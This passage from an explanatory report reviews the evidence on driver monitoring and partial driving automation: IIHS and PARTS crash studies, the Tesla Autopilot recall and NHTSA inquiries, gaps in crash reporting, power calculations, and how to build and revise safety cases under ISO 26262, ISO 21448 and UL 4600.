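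| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Rogues with ProPILOT had an advantage on motorways, but they had an even larger one on slow roads. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT can centre the car only when it is following another vehicle, and drivers rarely use such systems on local streets. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

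Headlights probably explain only part of the gap. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two headlight designs, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. But IIHS estimates that better headlights prevent about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night, while the Rogues with ProPILOT had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes in the dark. Another possible explanation is that people who pay extra for driver assistance drive more cautiously.

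The comparison with slow roads also has a weakness, because Cicchino had each car's total mileage but not its mileage on each type of road. If owners with ProPILOT did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less. Their crash rate per motorway mile would also be lower than the study's estimate, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

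The records show which systems a car had but not whether the driver was using them. Cicchino cites a field study in which Volvo drivers used partial automation for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If drivers used it for 20% of those miles and it halved their crash risk while it was on, motorway crashes would fall by only 10%. The Rogues with ProPILOT had 73 relevant rear-end crashes on motorways, far too few to detect a change of that size.

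Cicchino concludes that partial automation should be treated as a convenience feature until strong evidence shows otherwise. That is a sensible default, because drivers tend to look away more when the automation is on. The study found no convincing benefit, but it could have missed a modest reduction in crashes, and could just as easily have missed a modest increase.

Other evidence is mixed. Cicchino cites a 2022 study of General Motors cars by Leslie and colleagues, which found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free system. *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found significant reductions in relevant injury crashes for cars with lane centring. That study comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers pool their equipment data with the US government. It also found reductions for cars with lane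 keeping assistance, which steers only when the car is about to leave its lane. Every Nissan and BMW with lane centring in Cicchino's study also had lane keeping assistance. If that is usual in newer cars, the PARTS result does not show that lane centring prevents more injury crashes than lane keeping assistance alone.

### Why emergency braking is easier to evaluate

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. On motorways, Nissan Rogues with warning and braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with neither. Other US studies of several carmakers found reductions of 49% to 50% across all roads. PARTS estimates that rear-end injury crashes fell by up to 60%, with the largest reductions in cars from 2021 to 2023.

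The effect of emergency braking is easy to measure partly because it is large and partly because most drivers leave the feature on all the time. In contrast, Rogue drivers had to switch on lane departure prevention for every trip, and Cicchino found a reduction of only 11% in the relevant crashes, which was not statistically significant.

Emergency braking also leaves fewer crashes for monitoring to prevent. If it already prevents half of the crashes in which a distracted driver would hit the vehicle ahead, a warning can help only with the other half. But those remaining crashes may be severe, because emergency braking sometimes fails at high speed, as it did in the two BlueCruise crashes.

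### Whether monitoring helps people who drive manually

Lorry and bus fleets should be a good place to study monitoring in manual driving. A company can fit cameras to its existing vehicles and change nothing else, and the vehicles cover long distances on predictable routes. Deans and colleagues found that suppliers often advertise large reductions in fatigue and distraction incidents after installation. But the suppliers generally do not explain the scientific basis for these claims, which rest on data outsiders cannot see.

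A fall in incidents also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. If the camera system itself counts the incidents, the count may fall because drivers learn to meet the system's requirements, as the Tesla drivers with steering-wheel reminders seem to have done.

The timing of a purchase can also make cameras look more effective than they are. A company that averages eight crashes a year may buy cameras after an unusually bad year with 12. It will probably have about a third fewer crashes the next year, even if the cameras do nothing.

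The most important difference for private cars is that a fleet system usually does more than sound an alert in the cab. Staff may review the video to confirm that the driver was distracted or sleepy, then tell a manager, who may coach or discipline the driver. Deans and colleagues report that the industry considers these extra steps beneficial but has not agreed on how to measure their contribution. If crashes fell by 30% after a company introduced the alerts and the extra steps together, all of that reduction might come from drivers knowing that a manager could see them. A private driver has no manager, so the result might not carry over to private cars at all.

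A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning depots to three groups: one with cameras that record silently, one with cameras that also warn the driver, and one with both warnings and coaching. The difference between the first two groups would be the most relevant to private cars. Deans and colleagues call for public research on how well fleet systems work, and expect it to need a lot of data because crashes are rare. Independent funding would also help, because suppliers hold the existing data and two of them paid for the Virginia Tech tests of dash cameras.

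For private cars, Europe's distraction rule could eventually provide evidence. Researchers could compare crash rates for cars of the same model built just before and just after the carmaker added the warning. They would have to allow for other safety features added at the same time, and for drivers who switch the warning off.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall is the closest thing to a large experiment on monitoring under partial automation. It changed the way about two million cars supervised their drivers, mostly within a few months and through a software update.

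The recall followed a long investigation by NHTSA into Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because, for example, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the data were inadequate. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.
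- In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for instance on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, and 14 people died in them.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the first group. In 109 crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was in view for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for more than 10 seconds in 19. Investigators had data on how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

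These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, which is strong evidence that Tesla's monitoring did not ensure attention. It does not show that Autopilot raised the crash rate, because people driving manually also hit things they should have seen, and the investigators did not review a matching sample of manual crashes.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

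| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without realising | An optional setting that also switches off the speed control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers disengage later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
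| Warnings are easy to overlook | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. In April 2024 it opened a new inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were collisions with something ahead, six were losses of grip and five happened after the driver accidentally switched the system off. When engineers at the agency's test centre covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Owners of recalled cars also had to turn on the new slowdown setting themselves, and could turn it off again while driving.

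Fortune (2024) reported similar doubts from Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety. He found it hard to believe that there was much analysis showing the changes would improve safety.

### What the recall can and cannot show

The remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address, since 20 still happened, but that count alone is not enough to tell whether it prevented some. In the year to August 2023, investigators counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes happened between mid-December and late April, at a rate of fewer than five a month, an apparent fall of three-quarters.

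That comparison is much too crude to show that the remedy reduced crashes. The count of 20 was preliminary, the update reached cars gradually, and neither figure is adjusted for how far people drove with Autopilot on. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in certain turning lanes. Some drivers may have switched to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision and that the inquiry excluded.

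Better data could resolve some of this. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars using Autopilot with the remedy, using it without the remedy, and not using it at all. It also requested the date each car received the update and counts of warnings and suspensions. With these data, researchers could compare cars that received the update early with cars of the same model that received it a few weeks later.

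The time for such a comparison was short. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1.82 million of the 2.03 million cars had the remedy by the first quarterly report, in spring 2024. By the end of 2025, the figure had reached 2.007 million, leaving fewer than 24,000 cars without the remedy. Those cars make a poor comparison group because a car that has gone two years without a software update is probably unusual in other ways.

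Even perfect mileage data could not isolate the effect of monitoring, because Tesla introduced several changes together. The one-week suspension may also have kept the most distracted drivers off Autopilot, which would lower the crash rate with Autopilot on even if those drivers then crashed while driving manually. Researchers should therefore also count all crashes in the recalled cars, whether or not Autopilot was on.

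In 2017 NHTSA did a calculation of this kind and announced that crashes with airbag deployment had dropped by almost 40% in Teslas after the company introduced its automatic steering. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s* describes a later replication that used data obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and found that problems with the mileage figures undermined the conclusion.

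NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the 2023 remedy, so the public evidence at the end of 2026 is much the same as it was in May 2024, apart from the installation figures.

### Videos of sleeping drivers

New doubts about Tesla's monitoring arose in September 2026. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reported on a letter from Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, to the US transport secretary. The letter cited an NBC News count of 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla.

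If even one of these videos is what it seems, the safeguards can let a driver sleep for at least as long as the clip lasts. Almost every recalled car had the remedy by the time of the 2026 videos, although some may show Full Self-Driving or newer cars that were never part of the recall. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera blocked or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats. That is a good question, because the agency's own test with a covered camera had found no improvement in when warnings began.

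The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep or whether it is becoming more common. People film a sleeping driver because the sight is startling, but nobody films drivers whom an alarm has just woken. The number of videos could rise because more people own Teslas, more passers-by post clips, or some drivers pretend to sleep for an audience. The videos also don't show whether the same drivers would have fallen asleep in an ordinary car, where they would probably have crashed sooner.

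### What US crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Crashes qualify if they involve a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needed towing. The agency publishes most of this information, which is useful for spotting dangerous patterns, such as repeated collisions with parked fire engines, but cannot provide a crash rate.

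The most basic gap in the data is exposure, meaning how much driving produced the crashes. Carmakers do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them with the automation on. In a letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require this information (Senator Markey's office, 2026). According to the letter, the agency describes its reporting system as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies.

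Carmakers also differ greatly in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. The NTSB examined the reports filed between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and nine had each filed fewer than ten. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, the data that a car sends to its maker over the mobile network. Ford's cars also send data, but not whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB.

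Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives automatic data on 80 of them, and the other learns of 10 from customers. The first would look eight times as dangerous, although the only difference is that it collects better data.

Tesla misses crashes too. It mostly receives data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. Tesla may also receive no data if a crash destroys the antenna or happens where there is no signal. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had not picked up.

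Companies can choose their own comparisons when they publish safety figures. The two senators, drawing on a Reuters investigation, criticised Tesla for comparing airbag crashes in its own cars with a national count of crashes that required towing, many of which are milder. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. It attributed a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. All three choices would tend to make the system look safer.

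Another gap, just as serious for studying monitoring, is that federal rules do not require a car to record whether its partial automation was on, where the driver was looking, or which warnings sounded. In the two BlueCruise cases, investigators needed Ford's help even to establish that the system was active, and Ford had to get a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier to extract the monitoring data. Without this information in a crash database, researchers cannot tell whether the monitoring failed to notice a distracted driver or warned a driver who then did nothing.

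Researchers would also need to compare gaze data from crashes with samples from ordinary driving in similar cars on similar roads. If drivers had looked away for 3 seconds before 40% of crashes, researchers could not tell whether looking away raised the risk without knowing how often drivers do so on uneventful drives.

### How many crashes a study needs

Crash counts go up and down by chance, so a study needs a large number of them to detect a real change. Suppose researchers compare two groups of cars that cover the same distance, one with monitoring and one without. They want an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The number of crashes needed in the group without monitoring is approximately:

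crashes = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

Here r is the rate ratio, which is 0.8 for a 20% reduction, and ln is the natural logarithm. The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.0498, or about 355 crashes in the group without monitoring. The group with monitoring would have 20% fewer, or 284.

Crash rates let us convert a number of crashes into miles of driving. In recent years the US has had roughly 190 police-reported crashes and 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Cicchino notes that interstate motorways carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of crashes, which implies a rate there of about 73 crashes per 100 million miles.

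| Crashes that the study counts | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 190 | 187 million |
| Police-reported crashes on interstates | 73 | 486 million interstate miles |
| Rogues with emergency braking hitting the vehicle ahead on a motorway | 11.7 | 3.0 billion |
| Fatal crashes | 1.1 | 32 billion |

These figures are rough. For example, most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so researchers would need fewer miles if they counted every car in a crash.

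The distances a study needs are manageable for manual driving. If each car covers 12,000 miles a year, a one-year study would need about 16,000 cars in each group to record enough police-reported crashes, or about 2.7 million to record enough fatal ones.

Partial automation makes the task much harder, because only miles driven with the automation on count. Suppose 26% of a driver's miles are on interstates and the automation is on for 20% of those. A car driven 12,000 miles a year then contributes only 624 miles. To collect 486 million miles in a year, researchers would need about 780,000 cars in each group.

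A 20% reduction may also be optimistic. Deans and colleagues cite a NHTSA estimate that distraction contributed to 13% of police-reported crashes in 2023. If a monitoring system detected 60% of those distracted drivers in time to warn them, and half of the warnings prevented the crash, total crashes would fall by about 4%. Detecting a reduction that small would take about 9,600 crashes in the group without monitoring, 27 times as many as detecting a 20% reduction. The true effect could be larger, because police probably miss many cases of distraction, and distraction may matter more under partial automation.

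Researchers need less data if they study events that are more common than crashes, such as hard braking. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. But hard braking is an ambiguous measure of whether monitoring helps, because a distracted driver who never notices a stopped car does not brake at all, and a warning that works may cause a driver to brake hard.

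A carmaker with a large fleet could run a better experiment by using software updates to assign cars at random to different warning rules. It should not withhold a known safety fix from half of its customers, but it could compare two reasonable settings, such as requiring a half-second or a two-second look at the road to reset the timer. With a million cars in each group, it could detect a 20% difference in interstate crashes within a year under the assumptions above. If it counted only crashes with airbag deployment, which are about 18% of the total, the experiment would take more than four years. The carmaker would therefore need to match its cars to police reports, as Cicchino did, instead of relying on its own telematics.

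## Writing the safety case for a monitoring system

A carmaker must decide whether to release a monitoring system years before crash records could show that it works. It can justify the decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to use hands-free on these motorways", and divides it into subclaims that are easier to check. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the other parts. Evidence is an established fact that bears directly on a claim, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence or subclaims are enough to support the claim above them. A side claim is an assumption the argument needs, such as that the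 test drivers resemble the people who buy the car. A defeater is a doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. To counter this, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks them to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record their answers. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, because teams currently describe them inconsistently. The team then gathers evidence for or against the defeater. If the evidence supports it, the team has to change the system or the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

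For example, one defeater for the claim that a car's warnings limit distraction is that a brief look at the road resets the timer. The San Antonio crash confirmed this defeater for the Ford.

*Assurance 2.0* also requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. The EU's distraction test does this poorly, because a system that randomly misses one long look in five would still pass about 80% of the time. If an engineer initially thought such a system and a perfect one equally likely, a pass would raise the probability of the perfect one only from 50% to 56%.

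### What the three standards contribute

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), addresses hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems (*Road vehicles*, 2018). If the cabin camera froze on an image of an attentive driver, for instance, the software could keep reporting that the driver was attentive while they slept. The safety case would need evidence that the car detects this fault and responds to it. To earn monitoring points in Euro NCAP's assisted-driving grade, a car must switch the assistance off within 10 seconds of the monitoring failing, during which it would travel 313 metres at 70 mph.

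ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as the Ford system's inability to distinguish a phone from the road behind it. The standard gives lack of driver attention in a Level 2 car as an example.

The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The draft text listed by GlobalSpec gives the example of using a substitute hand to fool a hands-on-wheel sensor. If a carmaker classed phone use as feature abuse because the owner's manual forbids it, the safety case would omit one of the most predictable hazards. Drivers often ignore such instructions. In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37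 minutes that Autopilot was on.

Slides by Koopman (2025) set a stricter test, under which a safety case is incomplete until it establishes who or what prevents both misuse and abuse. This test is better for motorways, where other road users bear much of the risk.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, explains what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle must cover. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), its guidance applies from design through the whole life of the system. But UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) puts a human driver's vigilance and ability to take control outside the standard's scope. A carmaker can borrow the method for a Level 2 system, but conforming to UL 4600 would not show that anyone had dealt with the main risk, which is that the driver stops paying attention or can't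 take over.

ANSI/UL 4600 also does not set an acceptable level of risk, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains, so the carmaker has to choose one and defend it. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, adds that the independent assessor may work for the carmaker and that the carmaker does not have to publish the safety case.

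### A case for a hands-free motorway system

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a hands-free system, and the top claim in its safety case is that an ordinary owner using the system is no more likely to have a serious crash, per mile, than the same owner driving the same car manually on the same roads. The system works only on mapped motorways without roadworks, at up to 70 mph, when the lane lines are clear, emergency braking is on and the camera can find the driver's eyes.

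The hazards include a stopped vehicle that the sensors do not detect, lane lines that disappear in a bend, and a driver who is distracted, asleep, drunk or ill. The monitoring system can also create a hazard if it wrongly classifies an attentive driver as unresponsive and slows the car in a fast lane.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* offers a starting point for the subclaims. It requires evidence that a human supervisor is alert enough to respond in time, that they handle failures adequately, and that the failures are ones people can supervise. That framework is for test vehicles, and *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) extends it to driver assistance but still calls for a trained supervisor. Car owners don't have that training, so results from professional test drivers would not be enough.

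| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the system recognises a dangerous lapse in time | Tests on new drivers, with separate gaze measurements, at night and with sunglasses, plus the false alarm rate | The driver holds a phone in line with the road |
| Warning: the driver notices the warning and looks at the road | Recordings of owners who have used the system for months | Drivers learn to glance up just long enough to stop the warning |
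| Recovery: the driver understands the hazard and avoids it | Staged hazards on a track or in a simulator, with experienced users | The warning leaves too little distance to brake |
| Fallback: if the driver does not respond, the car brakes or stops safely | Track tests with stopped vehicles, in the dark, at up to 70 mph | The tests used lower speeds |

The last defeater applied to the Fords. The Mach-E did well in the emergency braking tests in use when Ford built it, but the tests with a stopped car ahead went up to only 25 mph in the US and 50 mph in Europe, so they could not support a claim about braking at over 70 mph.

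### Multiplying the probabilities

All the values in the following calculation are illustrative. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a hazard that the car has not handled appears while the driver is inattentive. The system detects the inattention in time in 95% of these episodes. When it does, the driver responds to the warning 80% of the time. When the driver responds, the response is quick and strong enough 80% of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is:

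P(D and R and S) = P(D) × P(R | D) × P(S | D and R) = 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.608

D stands for detection, R for a response and S for a sufficient response, and the vertical bar means "given". About 61% of the episodes end with a sufficient response. Of the other 392, the system misses 50, the driver fails to respond in 190, and the response is too late or too weak in 152.

Perfect detection would raise the result only to 0.64. Raising the driver's response rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.684, an improvement more than twice as large. With these values, the carmaker should improve the warnings before the gaze network.

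The second and third values have to be conditional probabilities, measured only over the episodes in which the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the carmaker instead measured three rates across all 1,000 episodes: how often the system detects the lapse, how often the driver would respond to a warning, and how often a response would be sufficient. If no episode had more than one kind of failure, 50 + 200 + 200 = 450 episodes would fail and 550 would succeed. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, only 200 would fail and 800 would succeed. The same three rates could therefore produce any overall success rate from 0.55 to 0.80.

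Failures at different steps probably overlap, because a very sleepy driver is both harder to rouse and slower to brake. The steps also depend on each other's timing, because late detection leaves the driver less distance to stop.

A carmaker could easily get these values from three different groups of people, for example detection from daytime volunteers, responses from owners and braking from simulator participants. Multiplying them would give a precise-looking number that does not describe any real group of drivers.

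Emergency braking could prevent a crash in some of the remaining 392 episodes. If it worked in half, 196 would be left. Its success rate could be much lower, even if it worked half the time in general tests, because these episodes occur only when the cruise control has already failed to deal with the hazard, and emergency braking often relies on the same radar and camera. At 20%, 314 would be left.

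### Does monitoring license a task people do badly?

A critic could accept all of this and still object to the product. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) argues that the definition of Level 2 assumes the driver's remaining tasks are complete, coherent and possible for a person to perform. Research on vigilance suggests that people are bad at these tasks. On this view, a camera that repeatedly reminds drivers to keep watching makes an unsuitable job look acceptable and may encourage them to rely on the automation for longer.

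The usual reply is that people will use partial automation anyway, so it is better to monitor them than not to. Whether this argument holds depends on what monitored automation is compared with. The next table continues the illustration and assumes that 40% of inattentive drivers would look up and react in time without a warning.

| Over the same distance | Automation without monitoring | Automation with monitoring | Attentive manual driving |
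|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that meet an inattentive driver and that the car has not handled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share in which the driver recovers in time | 40% | 61% | 40% |
| Episodes left | 600 | 392 | 120 |

Monitoring removes about a third of the dangerous episodes that occur with unmonitored automation, but leaves more than three times as many as attentive manual driving. The comparison with manual driving depends mainly on the figure of 200, which nobody has measured. The true figure would be higher if the automation handled many hazards that a person would miss. If it were above about 650, monitored automation would have fewer dangerous episodes than manual driving.

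Longer reliance on automation could cancel the benefit. If a driver covers this distance twice, once with unmonitored automation and once manually, 600 + 120 = 720 episodes are left. If monitoring persuades the driver to use the automation both times, 392 + 392 = 784 are left, so the driver is worse off overall even though each automated mile is safer. Drivers who trust the warnings might also look away more, and a 53% rise in inattentive episodes would cancel the gain over unmonitored automation.

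If a carmaker can improve monitoring in cars that people already own with a software update, the safety case can reasonably compare the update with the same automation and weaker monitoring, since that is the realistic alternative. This comparison is much less convincing for a new hands-free system, because the camera is part of what makes it acceptable to let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Without the camera, the carmaker would probably not sell the hands-free mode, so the case should compare the new system with manual driving.

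The manual drivers in that comparison should be ordinary people, who are sometimes distracted, in equally modern cars with emergency braking. Engineers use the term "positive risk balance" for the requirement that a vehicle be no riskier than a human-driven one. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a statistical average is not enough, and that developers must also address hot spots of risk. A vehicle stopped on a dark motorway is one example. All three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes were outside the Fords, so they were exposed to the risk without benefiting from the system's convenience.

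### Safeguards that complement monitoring

Limits on where the system works reduce the number of hazards the driver has to catch. Ford, for example, restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways, and the NTSB approved of this because it does not depend on the driver obeying a rule. But the map did not exclude the Philadelphia roadworks. Closed or narrowed lanes usually stop hands-free driving, but a lower speed limit alone does not. The car also did not shorten its alert times in the roadworks.

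A lower top speed gives the driver and the sensors more time to detect a hazard and shortens the braking distance. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, stopping takes roughly 110 metres at 70 mph, 86 at 60 and 56 at 45. Linking the cruising speed to the speed limit would also help, if the tolerance is tighter than Ford's 20 mph.

Emergency braking can save lives even when it cannot prevent a collision. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires it to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that braking from the same distance would slow a car travelling at 74 mph to about 39 mph before impact. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. However, above 62 mph the standard requires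 only that the brakes activate and does not set a minimum speed reduction.

A proposed amendment to the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow hands-free driving on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). A cautious carmaker would set its own limit at the highest speed at which it has shown its braking works.

A safe stop is for drivers who never respond. A car that stops in its lane becomes the kind of hazard that the Fords hit, so Euro NCAP gives extra points to cars that can move to a slower lane, and the most points to those that can reach the hard shoulder.

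### When an update reopens the case

A safety case applies to one version of the software. Both crashed Fords ran the original version of BlueCruise, so a later version would need its own evidence on brief glances and phone use. UNECE's UN Regulation 171 has separate sections on identifying software and on extending an approval after a modification. ISO 26262 also covers changes to existing systems, with safety work tailored to the change.

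After an update, the carmaker needs to work out which subclaims are affected. If it retrains the gaze network, it has to check the detection subclaim again, even if average accuracy improves, because the network could have become worse for drivers with glasses. If it changes the chime, it has to check the warning subclaim again. Allowing the system on more roads changes the operating conditions and could affect every part of the case.

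An update that improves only the automation can make the driver worse at supervising it. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the observed failure rate includes the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures the supervisor doesn't correct. Suppose an update cuts the automation's failures from 10 to 5 per million miles, but drivers relax and the share they fail to correct rises from 10% to 25%. Uncorrected failures would rise from 1 to 1.25 per million miles.

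### Field measures that should trigger a revision

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check a safety case against experience. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading measures, such as how often a sensor misses a pedestrian, from lagging ones, such as collisions. Leading measures are especially important for a monitoring system because crashes are too rare to reveal most problems quickly. The triggers below are illustrative.

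| Measure | What it tests | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Time during which the camera cannot find the eyes | Detection | Twice the level before an update |
| Warnings that get no response | Warning | More than the 20% assumed in the case |
| Time spent watching the road after a warning | Warning and recovery | A steady fall as owners gain experience |
| Emergency braking soon after a warning, per million hands-free miles | Recovery | A rise of a quarter |
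| Share of motorway miles driven hands-free | The comparison with manual driving | Well above the share assumed |
| Collision with a stopped vehicle without any braking | Fallback | One case |

One crash provides almost no information about a crash rate, but it can disprove a claim that the system always recognises a certain danger. The measures also omit any driver lapses the system fails to detect. To estimate how many it misses, the carmaker could ask some owners to share cabin video and have people label random samples of it.

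Cars would also have to record the right data. The NTSB recommended that new Level 2 cars in the US notify their maker of reportable crashes and record driver alerts, system faults and times when the system would not activate. A US rule from December 2024 lengthened the required crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add data on automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding it.

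Under UN Regulation 171, carmakers must report every year on how their systems perform and demonstrate their safety management to the approval authority every three years. The annual reports are due only until production of the system ends, according to GlobalAutoRegs, although the cars may stay on the road for many years afterwards. A document for a UN working group's May 2026 session includes questions about the legal basis for requirements that continue after production and which authority would be responsible for them.
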